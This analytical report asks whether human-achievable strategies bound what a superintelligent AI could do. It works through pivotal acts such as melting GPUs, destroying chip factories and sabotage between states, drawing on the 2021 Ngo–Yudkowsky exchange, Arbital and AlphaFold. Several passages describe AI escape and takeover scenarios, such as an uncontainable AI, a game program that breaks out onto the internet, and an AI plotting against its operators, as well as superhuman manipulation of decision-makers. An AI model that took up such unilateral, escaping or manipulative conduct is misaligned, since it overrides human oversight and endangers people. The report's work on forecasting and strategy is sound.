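# Human-achievable counterparts as a bound on what superintelligent agents could do

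## The question and where it came from

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI have described two ways to rid the world of the hardware for training a dangerous system. In one, an AI system far more capable than any person designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt the specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which modern AI runs. Nobody alive could build such machines. In the other, a group of states closes the factories that make those chips, bans the large clusters already running and prevents anyone from building replacements. That would take an enormous diplomatic effort, possibly backed by military threats, but governments have taken steps of each kind before.

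How much can we learn about the machine plan from the factory plan? If governments could get most of the way with treaties and inspectors, a superhuman AI could presumably get at least that far, and perhaps nobody needs one. If governments could not, the job might be hard for any agent, or only for governments. The same question arises for almost anything people imagine an advanced AI doing, whether designing a new technology or talking a head of state into a new policy. One can look for the human counterpart, which is the nearest thing people could do themselves with existing or foreseeable technology, and ask what it implies about the AI.

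The idea of melting chips comes from a fear about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and act across as many fields as a person can. AI developers may build AGI before long, and nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful system reliably pursue what its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. On this view, once the know-how spreads, many groups could build AGI, and a single careless group would be enough to cause disaster. A careful developer who got there first would therefore still have to worry about everybody else.

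### Superintelligence, strategy and pivotal act

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, but it is well short of omnipotent. In a written conversation in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a fellow researcher on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared a superintelligence with an imaginary time machine set to produce as many paperclips as possible. The time machine could pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, which the superintelligence could not do without rigging the draw. But Yudkowsky expected that if a person could see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, the superintelligence would get at least that many, by the same route or a better one. This leaves a wide range between what people can think of and what physics permits.

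A strategy is a course of action by which an agent brings about a stated outcome. Closing the chip factories is a strategy, but "being very persuasive" is not one until someone specifies who is to believe what, and what happens next. The agent can be a person, a company, an alliance or an AI, and the search for human counterparts depends on being able to transfer a strategy from one agent to another. Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, gave a reason to think this possible. In his notes on the exchange, he imagined a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time because it includes excellent general instructions for dealing with whatever competitors do. Such a plan is powerful whoever wrote it. But Soares also granted that a real AI would keep replanning as events unfolded rather than hand over a finished plan. People can follow a list of steps that an AI wrote,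 but it is much less clear that they can acquire its ability to revise the list every hour.

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post, traces the term to 2015 and to Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires a large positive difference "a billion years later" and treats the term as guarded, meaning that readers should resist stretching it. The temptation to stretch it is strong because almost any worthy project can claim some relevance to AI risk. For example, someone who wants a grant to study unemployed truck drivers can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Even if that argument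 is right, the study would be only one small input among thousands.

Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal event with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealer keeps going until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, because the odds barely change.

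Making some people qualitatively and significantly smarter than anyone now living would pass this test. So would a limited AI that copied human researchers into software and ran them much faster than normal. Arbital's worked example has fifty such researchers thinking 10,000 times faster, which gives them decades or centuries to work on alignment while little time passes in the outside world. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not pass, because the alignment problem would be no closer to being solved.

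Arbital lists the enhancement of human intelligence, with no AI involved, as a candidate pivotal act. The definition therefore doesn't rule out a pivotal act that people perform by themselves, though whether one exists is a question of fact. Arbital also lists a "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime" for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. This closely resembles the plan in which states shut the chip factories, which suggests that the human plan might come near the threshold without clearly crossing it.

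Until late 2021, the term "pivotal event" covered disasters as well as successes, so it applied to an AI wiping out humanity as well as to one saving it. Researchers repeatedly found that they lacked a precise term for the good events alone, so usage shifted, and Arbital's definition now includes only good outcomes. The disasters are called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both. Older texts may use "pivotal" in the broader sense. Under the narrower definition, pivotal acts are only part of this report's subject, since a hostile AI's strategies may also have human counterparts.

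The definition causes the most trouble when applied to delays. The forum post on the term complains that people call anything "pivotal" if it holds back AGI for a few years or decades. One reply points out that a delay can qualify if somebody has a way to use the time. If a second plan would succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years is enough. Factories can reopen, so judging whether closing them is pivotal requires considering what people would do in the meantime.

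Some critics would rather drop the concept. Another commenter under the same post argued that it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and sends people looking for heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of modest precautions, and the commenter expected most AI safety to come the same way. A defender of the term answered that AGI has no precedent, and that a rule of thumb drawn from ordinary complex systems gives no warning of the cases where it fails. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course, but objects to getting the whole change from one act by one person, institution or AI, partly because an institution does damage merely by being willing to attempt such an act.

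The critics have a point about comparing AIs with people, whatever one thinks of their wider case. The human counterpart of a single act by an AI will often be years of dull work by many organisations, so anyone who counts only single acts will wrongly conclude that people can do nothing comparable.

### The conversation of September 2021

The arguments about human counterparts are scattered across transcripts, definitions and comment threads, often as asides in other disputes, and no single text founded the debate. The clearest early statement of the disagreement is in the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, held on a chat server that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, had set up for the purpose. The first two sessions were on 5 and 8 September 2021, when both men's standard example of a language model was GPT-3.

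Yudkowsky began by saying that once AGI is possible, there will at best be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups have it and can choose not to scale it up to the point of destroying the world. Within that period, he said, somebody has to do something that stops everyone else from destroying it. If this did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, but as far as he could tell, "no such human-doable act apparently exists".

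He gave melting all GPUs as an example of the scale of act he meant. He said that he actually had a different act in mind, one that would be easier to align an AI to perform and was just as far outside acceptable political discussion, but he did not describe it. This makes his claim hard to check, because outsiders can't look for the human counterpart of an act he hasn't disclosed. They can only examine how close people could come to melting all GPUs or to performing the acts on Arbital's list.

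Yudkowsky also prefaced the published transcript with a request that nobody summarise it by calling any one remark his main idea. The warning is fair here, because the sentence about human-doable acts is a brief step in a conversation mostly about how minds plan and whether a system can be brilliant at science without also being good at taking over the world.

Ngo's first candidate for a pivotal act was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this a worse bet than nanotechnology, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, which he considered more dangerous territory than engineering tiny machines. Near the end of the second session Ngo put forward two others:

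- monitoring every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one, neither fearing that the other was racing in private;
- producing arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to frighten the key decision-makers into holding progress back.

Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would find these proposals insufficient, and he did. Yudkowsky replied that, given how countries have behaved historically, monitoring strong enough to prevent disaster once the know-how has spread is politically impossible, and the monitoring that politics allows is too weak. He added that the AI would not be doing much of the work, and asked why people had not done it already. He equated the compelling demonstrations with superhuman manipulation, which he called about the worst field in which to try to align an AI.

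The two replies raise opposite objections. Monitoring would require so little of the AI that people could attempt it unaided, while persuasion would require an AI more capable than anyone could safely build. The second reply needs a further reason to show that only manipulation would work. A demonstration can frighten a minister because it is true and easy to follow, and Ngo had listed proofs alongside arguments. Neither man pursued this. Ngo thought that geopolitics was not the best use of their time, and that they both had more to contribute on the nature of cognition.

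Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject of governments in writing. Later that month Ngo circulated a statement of his views, and in the comments on it the two of them and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed what it would take for states to shut the chip factories.

### What hangs on the answer

The most immediate issue is how capable an AI would have to be to end the danger, since a weaker system is easier to control. Arbital treats this as the central question for anyone who wants to build a deliberately limited AI, and asks which pivotal act the AI could perform without also doing certain other things, so that it would be much safer to build. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if somebody found a pivotal act consisting only of machine-checked proofs of theorems, it would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he did not know of one.

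His pessimism rests on a dilemma. A program that outputs the advice to go and save the world is easy to write and perfectly safe, but the advice is worthless. A plan that would really work must be hard to think of, or people would already be following it, and a system able to think of it must understand so much about the world that it is dangerous. This is a good argument about plans that are hard to think of. It overlooks plans that are easy to think of but hard to carry out, and closing the chip factories looks very much like one of those. An AI that only made such a plan easier to carry out might not need to be a genius. Ngo also had some historical evidence. He observed in his written statement that systems had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding with far less general ability than people had expected those tasks to require.

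The same comparison bears on how much harm a hostile AI could do. If a harmful strategy has a close human counterpart, defenders know roughly what materials and skills it takes and how earlier attempts went. If it has none, defences designed against human attackers may be useless. Estimates of how much good and how much harm an AI could do are also connected. Arbital describes an "advanced agent" as one with enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, good or bad. Yudkowsky thought the margin between the capability needed for each was thin, and told Ngo that an AI which designed nanotechnology while spending 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal. But destroying something generally takes less capability than protecting it, so an AI too weak for any pivotal act might still be able to cause a catastrophe.

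It is also doubtful whether anyone can forecast these matters at all. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 some people questioned whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. AlphaFold 2, a specialised DeepMind system with nothing like human generality, later solved it, and he admitted that he could not have predicted that such a limited system would do so by 2021. The sceptics had underestimated what was possible, and those who argued with them could not tell how little intelligence the problem would require. Human counterparts appeal to forecasters because they replace some of this guesswork with a record of what people have done, and with what resources. But that record is limited. Elsewhere in the conversation, Yudkowsky mentioned asking people in the sixteenth century for an mRNA vaccine, and remarked that a request for one dose would hardly differ from a request for a hundred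 million. A forecaster of the time who surveyed everything physicians could do would have found nothing resembling such a vaccine.

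## What counts as a human counterpart, and what kind of bound it gives

What people have done can replace guesswork about an AI only if someone first decides which human achievement to compare with which AI achievement. For example, closing the world's chip factories and melting the world's chips would both make it very hard to train a new system, but the two plans differ in most other respects.

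A human counterpart is the strategy within human reach that is closest to a given AI strategy in its outcome and its causal route, the chain of events that leads to the outcome. Strategies can also be compared by the resources they use, the time they take and their side effects. Which human strategy is nearest often depends on which of these five dimensions is used. Protein structures illustrate this well because there are figures for both the human and the machine achievements.

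### Nearness on five dimensions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For half a century laboratories have worked out these shapes one at a time, mostly by scattering X-rays off protein crystals and more recently with electron microscopes. Their public archive opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a review of its holdings. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026) reports that the archive had passed 250,000 entries by the end of February 2026, some of them for DNA and RNA. Laboratories submitted more than 20,000 structures in 2025.

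AlphaFold predicts a protein's likely shape from its amino acid sequence. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 predicted structures in version 6 of the public database, up from 214,683,829 in version 4. Version 6 has nearly a thousand predictions for every laboratory entry.

The human counterpart of this database depends on which outcome we want to match. If the outcome is a structure for each of those proteins, the nearest human strategy is a laboratory programme that works through the whole list, which would take about 12,000 years at the 2025 rate. The 2014 paper *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a cost of about $70,000 per structure for high-throughput laboratories, which comes to roughly $17 trillion for the full list. But if the outcome is a structure that a drug designer can rely on without further checks,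 the laboratories' existing archive is better, because a prediction is a hypothesis and is sometimes wrong, especially about the flexible parts of a protein.

In causal route, AlphaFold's nearest human counterparts, nearer than either of these, are the researchers who were already predicting protein shapes by computer before deep learning arrived. They tested their methods on unpublished structures in a contest held every two years. Like AlphaFold, they went from sequence to shape, but much less accurately. No human strategy comes close to AlphaFold in the resources and time it uses.

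Side effects complicate the comparison further. The laboratories' work produced a large body of measurements. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 structural biologists had contributed to it by 2022. AlphaFold's developers trained it on those measurements, so a comparison that treats the two strategies as rivals leaves out that the fast one needed data from the slow human one.

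Which human counterpart is nearest depends so much on the dimension of comparison that anyone who chooses the dimension after seeing the results can make an AI's feat look either ordinary or miraculous. It is safer to fix the outcome and a standard of quality in advance, then report how far apart the human and AI strategies are on the other four dimensions. A counterpart that reaches the same outcome by a different route still shows that people can get the result, but it helps much less in estimating what the AI's own route would require.

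### Findable, recognisable, executable

A strategy can be "within human reach" in three senses. It is findable if people could think of it, recognisable if they could see that it works when shown it, and executable if they could carry it out when told how.

The sixth game of the 2018 world chess championship shows how the three differ. Fabiano Caruana had an extra piece against Magnus Carlsen, who had set up a defence that looked unbreakable. Sesse, a Norwegian supercomputer, calculated that Caruana could force checkmate in 30 moves, beginning with a bishop move. Caruana missed it and the game was drawn. Any beginner can move a bishop to the right square, so the move was executable, but neither Caruana nor Carlsen, the two people best placed to find it, had done so.

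It is less clear whether the move was recognisable. Klein (2018), in *World Chess Championship Game 6*, quotes Carlsen's response on hearing it, "I am not going to disagree with the computers, I just don't understand it". The grandmaster Peter Svidler, commenting on the game, could not explain every variation even with Sesse's analysis in front of him. Both men accepted that the move won because they trusted the computer's analysis. ChessBase later published an analysis by the endgame specialist Karsten Müller explaining the win from a human perspective, so people did come to see why the move worked, given time and a known answer.

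Former world champion Garry Kasparov was asked whether he would have found the win at his peak. According to Africa Chess Media, he said no, but that he might eventually have found it by elimination if someone had given him the position as a puzzle with a known win. It seems that merely learning that a solution exists can make a strategy findable.

Kasparov also pointed out that the winning line requires Black to shut in his own knight, which he thought no human player would willingly do. This qualifies the claim that anyone could have executed the strategy. Anyone could have played the first move, but to win, a player would have needed the right answer to each of Carlsen's replies, either from memory or from someone telling them the moves during the game. Soares's worry about plans that need constant revision, from his notes on the 2021 conversation, applies even in chess.

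Protein structures fail a different test, which is whether humans can execute the plan. A plan to determine all 241 million in laboratories is easy to find, since it only requires doing the usual work more often, and biologists would recognise at once that it could work. They can determine the structures of most proteins individually, but not the whole list within any period that matters. A strategy can therefore be beyond human reach because of its scale alone, even when people understand every step.

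Some strategies fail all three tests. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth would cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner. Even if they saw the blueprint, they would not expect it to work, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that they did not know. They could hardly have built one either. An agent whose best strategies are like this from our point of view is strongly uncontainable. The chess example is milder, since Carlsen knew every rule that Sesse used.

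### What "foreseeable" covers

A human counterpart may use foreseeable technology, a phrase people use in three ways. The strictest sense covers only technology that somebody has already built. Even this sense needs a cutoff date and a list of allowed tools, because some AI systems are tools that people already use. A biologist in 2026, for example, can look up AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape. The list must therefore include AlphaFold when we compare humans with a future superintelligence, but not when we compare them with AlphaFold itself.

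A second reading includes anything engineers could design in outline from known science, and a third includes anything someone has forecast for a certain date. A 1993 prediction by Eric Drexler, archived by Elon University, mixes the two. Drexler, an engineer best known for promoting molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing that precisely controls individual molecules), said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, so that a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. He also said that detailed studies already showed how such devices could work. Nothing like this existed in 2015, which counts against the forecast but tells us very little about whether the devices are possible.

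Sources disagree about how badly forecasts that give dates do in general. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) holds that the futurists' record "really doesn't look so bad". In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored well-known futurists individually and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Either way, predicting when people will have a technology involves claims about budgets and priorities as well as science. Foreseeable technology here means technology in the first two senses only.

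Under the second sense, experts can still disagree about whether a design in outline would work. For example, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing (Drexler's later name for much the same idea) and found little consensus on whether it is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler calls the work of producing such designs exploratory engineering. It resembles the first stage of ordinary engineering, in which a designer sketches a product and checks that the sketch is coherent. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010), its purpose is to understand what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to make a product. Rockets are the standard example. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him on the early twentieth century,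 when physicists understood rocket propulsion well but nobody had the metalworking or engineering experience to build a large rocket.

The most ambitious published example is probably Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). It works through how humanity might send self-replicating probes to every galaxy it could reach, to find out how hard this would be for a civilisation. They wanted to know because easy travel between galaxies makes the absence of alien visitors more puzzling.

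They began by assuming that people will eventually be able to do under their own control anything that already happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. Since living things copy themselves and brains think, these assumptions allow self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence "over the next few millennia".

Next they put limits on the size of the replicator, the part of the probe that has to copy itself on arrival. A detailed design from 1980 weighed 500 tons and made conservative assumptions throughout, so they took that as the upper limit. The lower extreme was a design for a molecular assembler far lighter than a bacterium, but they knew of no way to build it. They settled on 30 grams, encouraged by the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns.

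The replicator has to slow down when it arrives, and the rocket equation gives the mass that must set out. In a form adjusted for speeds near that of light, it can be written as:

starting mass = final mass × exp( artanh(v/c) / s )

Here v is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light, and s is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c. For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put s at 0.0843. Slowing 30 grams from 80% of the speed of light then takes a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which they rounded up to 15. From 99% it would take more than a billion tonnes, so they limited the fusion probe to 80%.

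About 762 million galaxies are within range at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two probes to each, in case one hits a speck of dust, would take 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. To supply that energy, they proposed taking Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury itself. The panels power the mining, and the mined material becomes more collectors, which power more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process, the whole planet is used up in 31 years. If the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power and the launchers waste half of that, every probe could then be launched within six hours.

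The six-hour figure gives the paper its title, but it is the least robust number in the paper. If the replicator weighs 500 tons, the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg give both figures and say that both are trivial on a cosmic scale, which is enough for their argument about aliens. As an estimate of what people or machines could do in practice, the six-hour figure is uncertain by seven orders of magnitude.

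### Possible, but when, and by whom?

A design of this kind shows that known physics permits something, but not when it could be built. Armstrong and Sandberg say that checking a design against physics is the easy part, and that estimating "when, how and if" anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task". Readers sometimes miss this distinction. Epoch AI's essay, for example, describes them as arguing that humanity could launch such a project within decades, but their 31-year timeline starts with automated mining already running on Mercury, and the two allow millennia for reaching that point.

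A design also doesn't show who will build it, or when. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a human race with a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe, and remarked that real societies are unlikely to concentrate so hard on one goal. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and gunpowder could not. The first rocket to go that high flew 41 years later, for the German army, and nobody could have predicted the date or the customer from his equation. Epoch AI counts his result as a success for the method, though it admits that it selected its examples to make the point.

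The economist Robin Hanson pressed this objection against Drexler in 2013, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. Hanson accepted that physical law allows the full range of nanotechnology that Drexler had described, and called him one of his heroes. His complaint was that the method "says little about how fast we will acquire these capacities". Drexler's conclusions would be just as true if technology kept growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or if growth fell to a tenth of that rate and went on for millennia. Hanson's own guess was that people had come 10–30% of the way in 27 years, leaving one to three centuries to go. (A straight line through his numbers gives about 60 to 240 years, so he seems to have rounded up.)

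Drexler replied in a letter published on Overcoming Bias that he spoke of "potential rather than prediction". He also thought Hanson had measured the wrong thing. He said most work funded as nanotechnology was materials science, while chemists and molecular biologists had gone from building precise structures of hundreds of atoms to building structures of many millions.

Hanson was not persuaded that the potential for sudden progress made it likely. Drexler had argued that new designs could spread as fast as digital files, and that factories would no longer need long delays for prototypes and retooling. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that novels, music and software already have those advantages and do not improve much faster than they did before. In other words, removing a delay speeds up progress only if that delay was what held it back.

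Hanson seems to have the stronger argument about dates, and Drexler could concede it without weakening his case about what is possible. But Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries is for human researchers working at human speed, as a commenter under his post pointed out. Applying it to an AI requires further assumptions about how much of the work the AI would speed up.

### The floor

The simplest use of a human counterpart is to set a floor, a minimum estimate of what an AI could do. Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence would get at least as many paperclips as a person could see how to get is a floor. Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

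1. People could bring about a certain outcome by a certain strategy, with given resources and against given opposition.
2. The AI is at least as skilled as those people at every component task in the strategy.
3. The AI has access to the same resources, or to adequate substitutes.
4. The AI faces no stronger opposition than the people would.
5. Therefore the AI could bring about the outcome too.

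The second premise includes the word "every" because a strategy fails if any one step fails. An AI that can design excellent drugs but can't run a clinical trial, or get someone else to run it, has not matched a drug company. Epoch AI uses a version of the floor when it imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It argues that if those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could. This inference is sound for the cognitive work, but building things also takes laboratories and physical labor, so in Epoch AI's method the forecaster specifies what physical equipment the AIs control.

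Resources in the third premise include legal authority and other people's trust. A minister can close a factory by signing an order, but an AI with far better judgement cannot, because the order has force only if the minister signs it. Opposition also depends on who is acting. Governments that would admit inspectors from a treaty organisation might fight to keep out machines sent by an unauthorised AI. In both cases the AI may have another way to reach the same outcome, but the human example alone no longer establishes the floor.

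A strategy sets a floor on what an AI could do only if people can find it as well as execute it. Otherwise, the comparison is between the AI and people who have had help. Exploratory designs meet this condition only in part, since people have outlined them but cannot yet carry them out. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes the published analyses of nanotechnology as "physically attainable lower bounds". They may well be lower bounds on what the technology could do once somebody has it. Treating them as a floor for a particular AI also requires evidence that this AI could complete the designs and get them built.

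### The ceiling

A ceiling is a maximum estimate, and it is tempting to get one by running the floor backwards: people could not do this even with foreseeable technology, so an AI could not either. The valid version looks like this:

1. People could not bring about the outcome, even with foreseeable technology.
2. Either someone has searched every strategy open to the AI and found that none succeeds, or a physical law forbids the outcome.
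3. Therefore the AI could not bring about the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the second premise alone, so the first premise, about human failure, is unnecessary to the proof.

The premises that establish the floor do not establish a ceiling. Let H be the set of outcomes that people can reach and A the set that the AI can reach. If the AI matches people in skill, resources and freedom from opposition, then everything in H is also in A. These premises do not determine whether an outcome outside H is in A. A ceiling requires everything in A to be in H, which nobody could assume about a superintelligence. For example, Sesse could find the win that Caruana missed, although neither Caruana nor Carlsen could.

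Complete searches do exist. *Cognitive uncontainability*, on Arbital, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. A person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw. Chess computers use tables that cover every position with only a few pieces left, and no intelligence can do better within those tables. But these searches cover only moves on the board, so they don't limit what a program can do outside the game. The article's hypothetical example is a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own circuits as a radio to get onto the internet, then pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

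For physical law, LessWrong's example is that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The restriction to these reagents is necessary because nuclear reactions can change one element into another. The laws of chemistry therefore rule out one method of making gold from lead, but not the outcome itself. A limit on the outcome would have to rule out every method, as the conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. It would also have to rest on laws that we are right about, and the people who would have dismissed the air conditioner might have thought they were right about theirs.

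LessWrong mentions another source of limits, the absence of alien visitors, which also interested Armstrong and Sandberg. If any agent anywhere could travel faster than light, it would be harder to explain why none has arrived. This is only weak evidence, but unlike a list of human failures, it bears on what the most capable agents can do. When people have tried seriously for a long time and failed, that is still some evidence that a problem is hard. It makes a slightly more capable agent less likely to succeed, but it is weaker evidence the more an agent's abilities exceed ours.

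### Cost and time by analogy

People also use counterparts more loosely, to estimate the resources and time an AI's strategy would take. Epoch AI proposes that the forecaster pick a specific technology and define it concretely, state assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time or resources the AIs would need. Varying the assumptions shows which of them the answer depends on. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks.

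A human counterpart gives a much better bound than a growth rate picked from nature. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but robot factories are very different from fruit flies, and someone else could pick a slower-breeding animal and get a lower rate. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence by themselves.

An estimate by analogy is most reliable when the AI would take the same causal route as people. If an AI were negotiating a chip treaty, the length of past treaty negotiations would be a reasonable starting point, adjusted for any work the AI could do faster. If the AI takes a different route, the estimate can be worthless. At laboratories' cost and pace, determining 241 million protein structures would take $17 trillion and 12,000 years, but those figures don't apply to an AI that predicts the structures without determining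 each one in a laboratory.

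## Superhuman ways to stop AI research and their nearest human counterparts

Among the proposals for stopping AI research, melting the world's GPUs is probably the furthest from anything people could do. In a 2021 comment thread, Yudkowsky said he used it as an example because it was unrealistic. He thought any real pivotal act would sound outrageous, and with this one he could at least explain to shocked listeners why nobody would carry it out. Getting machines to travel over the whole surface of the Earth and find the right chips without harming people or vital infrastructure would itself be a huge alignment problem. He also couldn't see how anyone would realistically come to release such machines, even after solving the alignment problem.

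### Melting the chips

To count as pivotal, the machines would have to destroy the existing clusters, then stay in place and stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Preventing new systems matters more, because it would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban. The ban would also take effect quickly and without anyone else's agreement.

People in the thread doubted that even this would keep working. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and chip designers would work out how the machines identified their targets and design around that. Someone replied that whoever controlled the machines could respond with further measures. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as a computer, and what to do about a project that spreads its work over thousands of small ones. Even with superhuman machines, destroying more kinds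 of computer would delay AGI longer but also damage more of the economy.

### Destroying the chip factories

Participants in the thread also considered the crudest human counterpart, which is to destroy every chip factory on Earth by military force. One objected that this would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved enough for someone to build AGI on the old server farms. The world's situation would be different by then, but not obviously better. The reply was that someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years would gladly take ten more years, since that would multiply the time for alignment research by five to twenty. Another participant called the act borderline.

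Like the machines, this counterpart would act quickly and without consent. It would have almost none of their selectivity, because the world also needs chip factories for its cars, hospitals and telephones. The attack would also start a war with several countries at once. It would stop the supply of new AI chips but leave every existing one intact, whereas the machines would deal with both.

### How long a shortage of chips lasts

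The two sides of that argument were guessing at how fast better algorithms make up for missing chips. A short calculation shows what the guess depends on. Suppose that only 1% of the world's computing power for AI survives, and that the number of operations needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of r every year. The surviving chips can do what the full stock used to do after t years, where

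rᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln r

If r is 3, the old capability returns in about 4.2 years. If r is 6, it returns in about 2.6 years.

The threefold rate is an average from Ho and colleagues' 2024 work on past progress in algorithms, cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Progress can be much faster than average. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another invention of that size, soon after the chips disappeared, would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

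The sixfold rate is an assumption. It would hold if algorithms improved twice as fast as in the past, or if they improved threefold a year while manufacturers doubled the stock of chips every year. The second case shows that melting chips once, while leaving the factories open, would gain less time than the first figure suggests.

The delay could also be longer, because researchers find better algorithms partly by training models and seeing which ones work, and they could run far fewer of those experiments with 1% of the chips. If the yearly improvement fell from threefold to one and a half times, recovering the old capability would take more than eleven years. But researchers who had lost most of their chips would also have a strong incentive to get more out of the rest. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so the delay could plausibly last anywhere from two or three years to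 more than a decade.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the reduction in chips. Destroying 99.99% of the chips instead of 99% leaves a hundredth as many but only doubles the delay, to about 8.4 years at the threefold rate. Destroying less than 100% can't stop the research permanently if people can keep improving algorithms.

### Sabotage between states

Governments could instead target individual projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a stand-off called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Every state would know this in advance, so none would try, and superintelligence would be delayed. Rivals could escalate from covert interference to open attacks, giving the target a chance to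 back down at each step.

Sabotage shares some advantages of the chip-melting machines. It is quick, it doesn't need the target's consent, and in principle it is very selective, since ordinary uses of AI can continue. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that attacks would probably delay a project without stopping it, because developers can resume from the last good version of a model. Even the Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of sabotage by software, probably affected only 11% of the nuclear centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises described in the essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly, though the author admits that this is a small sample.

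Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI sabotage clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Owners can also rebuild a wrecked data centre or move the training elsewhere.

Hendrycks has proposed that states watch for a specific threshold, a project that puts thousands of AIs to work on fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months and be visible to rivals. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the same threshold on the grounds that such a project is the most plausible route to dominance, and adds that no state could rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. MIRI replies that this is about the last moment anyone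 could react, and that the gap between permitted work and disaster might be too short for a foreign intelligence service to notice anything.

Suppose the saboteurs do notice, and each attack delays a project by a few months. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a few months would matter much, and points out that states have seldom struck first even when the threat was clearer. To extend the delay to decades, the saboteurs would have to attack repeatedly, and the target would learn from each attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. It also says that security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for foreign governments to see in and do damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such stand-off to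 be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

The defenders' best answer is that large AI projects still depend on huge, centralised computing sites, which states can watch and cripple. One defender, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states that value this mutual vulnerability might agree to preserve it by keeping their computing power in a few places and being open about how they use it. That seems right, but these states would already have agreed to most of what a treaty would require.

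### A treaty with a register of chips

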